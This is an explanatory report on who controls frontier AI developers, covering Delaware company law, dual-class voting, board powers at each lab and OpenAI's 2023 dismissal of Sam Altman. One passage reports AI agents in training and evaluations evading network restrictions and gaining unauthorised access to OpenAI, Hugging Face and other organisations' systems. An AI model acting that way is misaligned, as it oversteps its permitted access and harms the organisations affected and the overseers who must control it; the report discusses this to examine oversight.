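# Founder and executive control over frontier AI developers, and the structures meant to check it

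## How is control over a company held, and why does it matter at an AI developer?

A frontier developer is one of the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The leading ones outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. China has several more, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. At each company, a founder or chief executive and a handful of colleagues decide what its models are trained to do, when they are released and who may use them. Directors, shareholders, trustees, courts and public officials all have some claim to overrule those people. How far they can do so in practice depends partly on company law and partly on circumstances that no legal document records.

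### From shares to the chief executive

American company law is mostly state law, and Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do, and it normally acts by a majority of the directors present. The bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers, including the chief executive, hold their posts. In practice, the board hires the chief executive and can dismiss them by simple majority. Shareholders have no direct vote on the post, so an owner who wants to remove the chief executive has to persuade the directors or replace them.

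Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. Under the code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, only the board and anyone the charter or bylaws authorise may call a special meeting. The default voting rule is plurality, so the candidates with the most votes fill the seats. A director can win without a majority, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216*, a teaching text, notes. If a seat has only one candidate, usually the sitting board's choice, a single favourable vote is enough.

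Holders of a majority of the votes can usually also remove directors between elections without giving a reason. But if a company staggers its directors' terms over three years, shareholders can remove them only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise, and a challenger needs two annual meetings to win most of the seats. If the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, only that class can remove those directors without cause.

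The charter, which Delaware calls the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state. *Subchapter I. Formation* of the same law lets the charter's drafters define and limit the powers of directors and shareholders in almost any way that state law does not forbid, and require more than a bare majority on chosen questions. Bylaws are the company's working rules and may not contradict the charter. Shareholders can change them, and a charter may let the board change them too. *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* requires the board to propose a charter amendment, so the board can block one by declining to propose it. For most changes of substance, it also requires approval by a majority of all outstanding votes, with a separate vote for any class of shares whose rights would suffer.

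Directors and officers also owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first. Directors seldom have to pay damages for carelessness. A charter may waive damages for it, though never for disloyalty or bad faith, and the law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. If a board approves a dangerous product because management reported that it was safe, shareholders probably cannot collect damages from the directors.

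### The arithmetic of dual-class stock

Each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Founders who want to sell most of a company but keep control of it use the charter to create dual-class stock, which has two or more classes of shares with different numbers of votes per share. Typically, the public buys shares with one vote each and the founders keep shares with ten.

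Suppose a founder holds a fraction x of the equity, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder casts 10x votes for every 1 − x that the others cast, so the founder's part of the total is

10x / (10x + 1 − x) = 10x / (1 + 9x).

This exceeds one half when 20x > 1 + 9x, or when x is more than 1/11, about 9.1% of the equity. If each founder share carries k votes, the threshold is 1/(k + 1), so twenty-vote shares lower it to about 4.8%.

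| Founder's part of the equity | Votes, at 1 per founder share | Votes, at 10 | Votes, at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 51% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 69% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% | 83% |
| 40% | 40% | 87% | 93% |

A founder may be able to control a company with less than half the votes. A guest on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance describes 51% of the shares in a single-class company as an absolute lock and 30% as effective control. Delaware's rules on conflicted deals also recognize control below a majority. They define a "controlling stockholder" as someone who has a majority of the votes, can name most of the board, or has at least a third of the votes and also manages the company, if that combination amounts to majority power. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder can hold a third of the votes with under 5%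 of the equity. Stock exchanges apply a stricter test. They treat a company as "controlled" only if a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, and they let such a company skip some of their rules on board independence.

When SpaceX listed in June 2026, Musk had about 42% of the economic rights and more than 80% of the votes (Adams and Ferreira, 2026, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*). (The formula would give him 88% if he alone held ten-vote shares, but other insiders also hold some.) Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small Minority Controllers*, examined the governance terms of dual-class companies and found that the controller could sell down to less than 10% of the equity without losing control in over 80% of cases, and could go below 5% in over 30% of cases. Some charters fix the controller's votes however few shares remain. Other companies issue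 shares with no votes, as Google did years after its listing, which lets founders part with stock and keep control.

Bebchuk and Kastiel object that a controller with a small stake has poor incentives, because shareholders cannot remove them and they bear little of the cost of their mistakes. By contrast, shareholders can remove a manager who owns little of a widely held company, and a majority owner, though immovable, bears most of the cost of their own mistakes. The argument is persuasive in theory, but there is less evidence of harm than one would expect. Adams and Ferreira report that companies with unequal voting rights rose from about 10% of American IPOs in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, with the recent growth concentrated in founder-led technology firms. They found no sign that chief executives of dual-class firms stay in office longer, and they judge the research on company value inconclusive.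 Dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. But these studies are about shareholders' money, so they offer almost no guidance on whether a founder who controls the votes will handle a hazardous technology well.

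### Companies with a stated purpose

Under *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* of the Delaware law, a public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose charter must name at least one public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both PBCs.

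The duty is easy to satisfy. A director meets it with any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve that decision. The board must report on its progress to shareholders at least every two years, against standards it chose itself. It doesn't have to publish the report unless the charter or bylaws require that.

Only shareholders can enforce these provisions. Directors owe no duty under them to the people who are supposed to benefit, so a user or bystander harmed by an AI system cannot sue over the balance, though other laws may still help them. Shareholders who sue must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, 2026, so a plaintiff needed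 about 22,500 of them. Without the $2 million alternative, a plaintiff would have needed about 340 million shares, worth around $30 billion, based on Lichtenberg's figure of 846.8 million shares for about 5% of the company.

Even a shareholder who gets to court may not win damages. Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the charter is stricter, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, so the usual waiver of damages covers it. The board and the holders of a majority of votes can also delete the purpose through the ordinary amendment procedure, unless the charter requires more. A founder who controls both can therefore drop the commitment that was meant to bind them.

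A nonprofit parent, unlike a PBC, has no owners. A Delaware nonprofit corporation issues no stock, and its members have no claim on its profits. It can control a business by holding the power to choose the business's directors, as the OpenAI Foundation does with OpenAI Group, a PBC. The nonprofit has no shareholders who could vote out its board, and the board can amend the charter by itself unless the charter provides otherwise.

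Trustees ordinarily hold property for named beneficiaries, but in a purpose trust they hold property, such as shares, and must use it for a stated purpose. Anthropic combines a purpose trust with a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, while a separate founders' share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The directors run the company, and the trustees pick their own successors, much as a hospital's board does. The company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders may go to court to enforce the trust, but the public may not.

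### Formal and practical power

A body's formal power is what the legal documents allow it to do, while its practical power is what it can do when staff, investors and suppliers resist. OpenAI's board clearly had the formal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but it took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Staff loyalty is the most obvious source of practical power, because researchers can take their skills to a rival and leave the board with little to govern. Frontier developers also spend ahead of their income, which gives power to whoever can raise or withhold the next round of money. Computing contracts constrain the board too, because the company would still owe lease payments if directors paused a training run. Anthropic's filing for its listing disclosed $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases,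 as Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Some creditors are also shareholders. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay for that equipment and, according to Zinner, bought about $1 billion of its stock in November 2026. A supplier in that position can put pressure on management without a seat on the board.

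Information may be the least visible source of control. Directors meet a few times a year and rely on managers for information, and managers rely on engineers. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) use the episode to argue that control requires authority, information, independence and enough time to act. They write that overseers may keep formal authority but lose practical control if a system changes faster than they can understand it.

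Those two months of delay also help explain why control matters more at a frontier AI developer than at most companies. Investors in a badly run retailer lose money, on terms they could read before they bought. A badly run frontier developer could also harm people who own no shares and have never used its product. Some insiders think the danger is very high. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. That is one researcher's judgment, and others would put the chance far lower, but even a much lower chance would justify scrutiny.

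Outsiders can see little of what happens inside AI developers. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The public knows about these incidents because Anthropic chose to search for them and publish what it found. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which should let outsiders see more. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that access is different from authority, and that no leading developer had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

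### Leadership capture

Leadership capture occurs when the people who run a company control the bodies meant to oversee them. A chief executive who holds most of the votes has this control from the start, on terms the company discloses to investors. At other companies, capture tends to happen gradually, and each step may be lawful.

Control over a company usually begins with a say over who oversees it. Under Delaware law, the fact that an interested person nominated or voted for a director is not by itself evidence that the director lacks independence. A director who owes the seat to the chief executive can therefore still count as disinterested when the board votes on the chief executive's affairs. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a blunter test for any supervisor, which is to ask who can fire them and who pays their pension. Their example is Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that took millions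 from the energy company Enron, signed its accounts and collapsed along with it.

Leaders can also leave the overseers in place but control what they learn, and this rarely requires lying. Management writes the board papers, decides which incidents count as minor and chooses when to raise them. The law protects directors who rely on officers' reports, which gives them little reason to investigate further.

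A third route is to rewrite the rules. An ordinary company's board creates committees and sets their powers by resolution, so a safety committee that isn't protected by the charter or an outside agreement lasts only as long as the board wants it. The way a rule is drafted can also make a check ineffective. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a power to stop a release may have triggers so narrow that they never apply.

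The last route is to threaten to leave. Musk runs Tesla, which has a single class of shares, so he could not rely on extra votes when he asked for more control there in 2025. He told investors, in a remark that Adams and Ferreira quote, that he did not "feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted". Such a threat needs no clause in a charter, and it works when investors believe that the company would be worth much less without the person making it. Directors who share that belief may give way before anyone resigns.

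## Who can remove the chief executive at each frontier developer?

Musk has about 82% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI, and SpaceX's charter protects his job by name. He lacked that control at Tesla, where he had to threaten to leave because other shareholders could outvote him. Chief executives of other frontier developers are less secure than Musk is at SpaceX. Their security depends mainly on who elects the directors and whether anyone could quickly replace directors who dismissed them.

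### SpaceX and xAI

xAI is the basis of SpaceX's AI division, so whoever controls SpaceX controls xAI. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. The terms of his control appear in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus that the company filed on June 3, shortly before its shares began trading.

SpaceX sold Class A shares, which have one vote each, to the public. Musk and a few others hold Class B shares, which have ten votes each. The Class B holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. All shareholders vote together on the remaining seats, and Musk has a majority of those votes too.

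Under SpaceX's charter, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. He holds more than 90% of those votes, so even a unanimous board could not dismiss him without his consent. At most founder-controlled companies, the directors can vote to dismiss the founder as chief executive, though they may lose their own seats for it. Musk can dismiss SpaceX's directors without giving a reason. He doesn't need a meeting to do so, because shareholders with enough votes can act by written consent, without prior notice.

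Musk could keep this protection after selling most of his stock. Class B shares generally turn into one-vote Class A shares when their owner sells them, but Class B holders elect 51% of the board as long as any Class B share exists. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them all, Musk could outvote them within the class by holding slightly more, which would be about 3.6% of SpaceX's total stock. He could sell all his Class A shares and nine-tenths of his Class B shares, fall to about 24% of the overall vote, and still choose most of the board and veto his own removal.

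Musk also votes SpaceX shares that he has not yet earned. About 1.3 billion of his Class B shares are restricted stock that vests only if he meets certain conditions, and these shares carry about a fifth of all votes in the company. The conditions for a billion of them include valuation targets of up to $7.5 trillion and a Mars colony of one million people, according to Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*.

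Other shareholders have few ways to resist. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas law lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its shares, for anyone who sues on its behalf. SpaceX set the minimum at 3%, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Among its other directors and officers, only Antonio Gracias, whose investment firms hold about 500 million shares, exceeds that minimum. To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder must also own 3%, hold it for at least six months, and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. The Council of Institutional Investors warned SpaceX in a letter that buyers of Class A shares would have little or no voice in its governance (CII, 2026).

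The board has some outsiders. Quartz (2026) reports that Roelof Botha, a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Sequoia, joined as an independent director days after the listing and sits on the audit committee. But SpaceX uses its status as a controlled company to avoid the rule that only independent directors may set pay and choose nominees. Business Reporter expected Ira Ehrenpreis, a longtime Tesla director whom SpaceX judged independent under Nasdaq's rules, to chair the committee responsible for both tasks. Ehrenpreis could not keep his seat against Musk's wishes.

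A merger with Tesla could change the percentages. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said at its December 2026 annual meeting that the two companies were still working through questions about a possible deal, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). A merger would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares. At SpaceX, certain mergers need the approval of the Class B holders, which in practice means Musk.

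### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

xAI once had a formal commitment to the public. Musk set it up in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form much like Delaware's PBC. Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment each year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

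The commitment lasted little more than a year. Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status* reports that xAI's Nevada records no longer included the benefit language by May 9, 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* notes that Musk was then in a legal fight with OpenAI and had accused it of abandoning its founding mission. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology later found the change in xAI's filings. A summary on Dailymotion of CNBC's report adds that xAI never published an impact report, and that Musk's lawyer still called it a public benefit corporation in court filings in May 2025.

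Sacra describes the status as one of the few formal legal checks on xAI's speed-first approach. It was probably a weak check even while it lasted, since xAI published none of the reports and Musk controlled the company. The episode provides little evidence about whether xAI's conduct changed, but it shows that a controlling founder can drop a public commitment without his own lawyer noticing for a year.

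### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has more than 61% of its votes, according to a shareholder proposal in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in the database of PRI, a network of investors. He is not known to have a clause like Musk's protecting his job as chief executive, so Meta's directors could lawfully dismiss him. But he could then vote them out and have their successors reappoint him, as any director considering his dismissal would know.

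Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed that Meta's board move to one vote per share, preferably by phasing out Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes within seven years. The pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management filed the 2026 proposal, according to Boardroom Alpha, a governance data firm, and argued that Zuckerberg's control had enabled governance failures and large penalties. The board opposed the proposal.

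The vote took place on May 27, 2026. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the result as 1.31 billion votes for and 3.65 billion against, so the proposal won about 26% of the vote. But the ten-vote Class B shares at the meeting, most of them Zuckerberg's, carried 3.42 billion votes. If their holders cast all of those against the proposal, about 85% of the other votes were in favour. The proposal's backers put outside support at 84% in 2024, according to an earlier version of the proposal on PRI's site, so outside support and the share structure have both barely changed.

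These percentages are estimates because Meta does not publish results by share class. A separate 2026 proposal asking it to do so also failed, although, on the same assumption, about 65% of outside votes supported it.

By the same method, John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, appears to have lost the outside vote in the election of directors, with about 56% withheld from him, but he kept his seat. Zuckerberg won about 79% of the outside vote. Meta's other shareholders apparently want the power to remove Zuckerberg, but most of them would not have used it in 2026.

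### Alphabet and the head of Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where the chief executive and the controlling founders are different people. As of April 6, Larry Page had 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had less than 1%, and BlackRock, the largest outside holder listed, had 2.5%.

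Page and Brin hold 52.7% of the vote through shares that make up about 6% of Alphabet's stock. Their Class B shares have ten votes each, ordinary Class A shares have one, and Class C shares have none. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the year's votes, puts Class C at 45% of all shares and says Alphabet uses it for all employee stock awards. Alphabet can therefore pay its staff in stock without diluting the founders' votes. Selling shares to investors also makes little difference. The prospectus for a 2026 offering, in a copy from the broker Stifel, put Class B's portion of the vote at 58.8% after the offering, down from 58.9% in April.

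The two founders together hold about 53% of the votes, so nobody can outvote them if they agree, but neither has a majority alone. If they disagreed about Pichai, or about the directors who would decide whether he stays, the other shareholders' votes would decide the outcome. To win, Page would need about 23 of the remaining 47 percentage points, and Brin would need about 25.

Pichai is much easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk. Alphabet's board has ten members: Page, Brin, Pichai and seven directors whom the company counts as independent. Any six directors could dismiss him. The seven independent directors could therefore do so even if both founders objected, although the founders could then replace them. To remove Pichai themselves, Page and Brin would need to persuade only four other directors or elect new ones.

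The head of Google DeepMind can have great practical power but has no formal protection against removal. Alphabet's chief executive and controlling founders can all act to replace the lab's head, who has no vote on the board and no block of shares large enough to matter. Alphabet's ownership table covers all 14 of its directors and executive officers, and the lab's head is not among them. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more independence from Google and failed to get it.

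Alphabet's outside shareholders, like Meta's, favour equal voting rights. A proposal for one vote per share won 31.1% of the vote at the annual meeting on June 5, 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that support was 96% without the Class B votes, assuming all Class B holders sided with the board. On the same assumption, outside shareholders rejected the executive pay programme, with about 41% in favour. The pay vote is advisory, and the next one is due in 2029.

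Investors were much less keen on proposals about AI. At Alphabet, an estimated 12% of outside votes supported adding AI oversight to the audit committee's charter, and 38% supported a report on how the company oversees the data it uses for AI. A similar proposal on AI data won about 33% of the outside vote at Meta. Investors may have had sensible objections to the wording, and some thought existing committees were enough. Equal voting would make the chief executive answerable to shareholders, but these results give little reason to expect that it alone would make the companies more cautious about AI.

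### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, and neither has a controlling founder. Each has one class of common stock with one vote per share. Chief executives Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon each own well under 1% of their companies. Bill Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020. Jeff Bezos is still Amazon's executive chair and largest individual shareholder, but he has no more than about a tenth of the votes and would need the support of many other shareholders to overturn a board decision.

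Directors at either company could dismiss the chief executive and keep their seats if the large investment funds agreed with them. The directors would rarely need a formal vote. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, announced his retirement in 2013 after directors pressed him to change the company faster and an activist investor bought shares. He owned about 4% of the stock, which was too little to protect his job.

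A chief executive is easier to remove when no founder controls the company, whether the reasons are good or bad. Shareholders in such companies can enforce their own interests, which may conflict with caution. A board worried about its next election may be quicker to remove a chief executive for missing a profitable release than for approving a dangerous one.

### Smaller private labs

Private companies do not have to publish proxy statements, and what is known about their voting terms comes mostly from press reports of fundraising.

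Thinking Machines Lab has the most unusual reported terms. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded and leads the company. According to press reports on its 2025 fundraising, she has more votes on the board than all the other directors combined. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give one director more votes than another. The founding staff also reportedly hold shares with 100 times the usual votes and have let Murati vote those shares by proxy. Whoever votes such shares can control a company with about 1% of its equity.

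If those terms still apply, Murati is at least as secure as Musk. Musk can replace directors who oppose him, while Murati can outvote the directors on her own board. It is unclear from the reports whether she may vote on her own dismissal or whether investors negotiated exceptions.

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, has published nothing about who elects its board, how its shares vote or who could remove him. The company says it plans to build superintelligence without releasing commercial products first, so outsiders also have no product record to examine.

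The French developer Mistral is a simplified joint-stock company, so its articles of association, rather than general law, determine how its president is appointed and removed. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, announced in September 2025 that it was buying about 11% of Mistral and would take an advisory seat on its strategic committee. Mistral has not announced how votes are divided between its founders and investors, or what it would take to remove its chief executive, Arthur Mensch.

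### Where a board could act

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken the choice of some or all directors away from ordinary shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's business, and Anthropic's trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, as Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The founders' special share controls the election of the other three, according to Lichtenberg. The table gives the position at each developer as of December 2026, using the latest public figures.

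| Developer | Who elects the board? | Who can dismiss the chief executive? | Leader's share of votes | Has a board ever done it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board | Sam Altman has no reported power to elect directors | Yes, in 2023, but Altman returned four days later |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven; the founders' share controls the other three seats | The board | Dario Amodei and six co-founders jointly control 50.1% | No |
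| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Shareholders; Page and Brin have 52.7% | The board, which the founders can replace | Pichai: under 1% | No |
| Meta | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has a majority | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg: over 61% | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Class B holders elect 51%, all shareholders the rest; Musk controls both votes | Only Class B holders, so in effect Musk | Musk: about 82% | No |
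| Microsoft | Shareholders, one vote per share | The board | Nadella: under 1% | No, though Ballmer retired under pressure |
| Amazon | Shareholders, one vote per share | The board | Jassy: under 1% | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Not public | Murati can reportedly outvote the board | Not public; she reportedly votes the founders' 100-vote shares | None known |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not public | Not public | Not public | None known |
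| Mistral | Not public | Not public | Not public | None known |

A board's dismissal of its chief executive would be most likely to last at Microsoft and Amazon, where no single person could reverse it. Alphabet's directors could remove Pichai without being overruled if at least one founder supported them or stayed neutral and enough outside shareholders agreed. Meta's directors could remove Zuckerberg, but his dismissal would last only until he replaced them. SpaceX's directors cannot remove Musk.

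On paper, Anthropic's board is stronger than Meta's. The trust elects four directors, who form a majority, and the founders cannot use their special share to remove them. Those four could dismiss Amodei even if all seven founders objected, as long as the trustees supported the decision. Nobody has tested this, and staff and investors might resist.

The lack of past dismissals is weak evidence about whether any of these boards would remove a chief executive. Directors often persuade a chief executive to retire, as Microsoft's did, and a competent leader may never give them cause to act. But where a founder controls the board's election, directors have an obvious reason not to try, because the founder can vote them out. No founder had that control over OpenAI's directors when they dismissed Altman in November 2023, yet most of them lost their seats within a week.

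## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

Sam Altman's dismissal lasted four days, from November 17 to 21, 2023, and three of the four directors who had voted for it lost their seats as a result. Several participants have since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so the directors' reasons are much better documented than they were at the time, but why the dismissal failed is still disputed.

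### A board with full legal power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise capital, capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a later appeal against weakening that control, describes the arrangement as a way to keep the charitable mission ahead of profit. According to Fortune (2023), investors and employees had to sign an undertaking that OpenAI's founding charter "always comes first". Microsoft had no seat on the board, though it invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

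The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. *Non-profit motives*, a press analysis from that month, describes the board as "answerable only to itself".

The board had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, chairman Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were co-founders of OpenAI. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. A majority was four, so Sutskever and the three independent directors could remove Altman only if all four agreed.

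The four directors who dismissed Altman had only recently become a majority. Three other directors left during 2023 and the board had not replaced them, so it had shrunk from nine members to six, and a majority from five to four. In sworn testimony on October 1, 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

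The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, so they had nothing to gain from its growth. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had none either. The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk's lawyer challenged that statement at the trial because Altman had an indirect interest he had not disclosed to the senators. That interest gave him no votes over the board.

### From dismissal to return

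Altman was in Las Vegas, about to watch a Formula One race, when he joined a video call around noon on Friday, November 17. Sutskever told him the board had dismissed him and would announce it shortly. Altman asked how he could help, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 that is based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

In its announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no example. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and said that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers. Microsoft had received almost no notice.

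Over the weekend, investors and OpenAI's executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. The executives argued at a meeting with the directors that the company would collapse without him, and that this would defeat its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company collapse would be consistent with the mission. Her answer had some basis in the charter, which also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build safe and beneficial AI. But it was damaging to say this to people whose jobs were at stake, and the staff soon quoted it against her.

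The board looked outside OpenAI for new leaders. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors, probably on the Saturday, about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors being much more supportive. The directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, who raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

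On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. By then, Murati was trying to rehire both men. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, after two other candidates reportedly turned down the job.

Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team and was ready to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff, as Altman later confirmed. On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the directors resigned. The letter had 599 signatures when it was published, about 700 when Silicon Republic (2023) reported on it, and eventually 745, or about 97% of the company's 770 employees. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after voting for the dismissal.

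The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of existing shares, including employees' shares, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

The board held out for another day. It was prepared to test whether employees would really quit, and venture investors were exploring legal action, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Shear, the board's own appointee, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter account of the week.

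The two sides settled on the night of Tuesday, November 21. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman returned to the company, but neither got his board seat back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two newcomers joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman accepted an investigation into the events. In messages to the staff, Altman and Taylor said Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the new board. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers.

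### Why the directors acted

The most detailed surviving account of the complaints is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the three independent directors. He had already told them his concerns, and they had asked for screenshots as evidence. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever testified that he thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a second memo, which criticised Brockman.

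Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He claimed in the memo that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but he had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He did not check it with Lightcap. He suggested several people for the directors to interview, but did not know whether the directors had spoken to any of them. When a lawyer asked why he had not approached the people named in the memo himself, he said that it had not occurred to him, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

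At the 2026 trial, Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, 2026). The memo described what appears to be the same episode, involving the model GPT-4 Turbo. More broadly, she testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Her testimony confirms that she stood by what she had told Sutskever, but it does not give the directors a second, independent witness to the safety board episode.

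Toner said in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust rather than AI safety (Fortune, 2023). She gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024, saying that Altman had withheld information about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had misinformed the board about the company's few formal safety processes. At the trial she said that there was no single cause but a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). Another former director who had voted for the dismissal testified to a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026).

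These witnesses have interests of their own. Toner had lost her board seat, and Murati and Sutskever now run rival labs. But Sutskever also has reasons to protect OpenAI. He put his remaining stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and he believed OpenAI was paying his legal fees. He still confirmed the memo under oath, which makes his testimony against Altman harder to dismiss. He had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so the complaints did not arise from a sudden quarrel that November.

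### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

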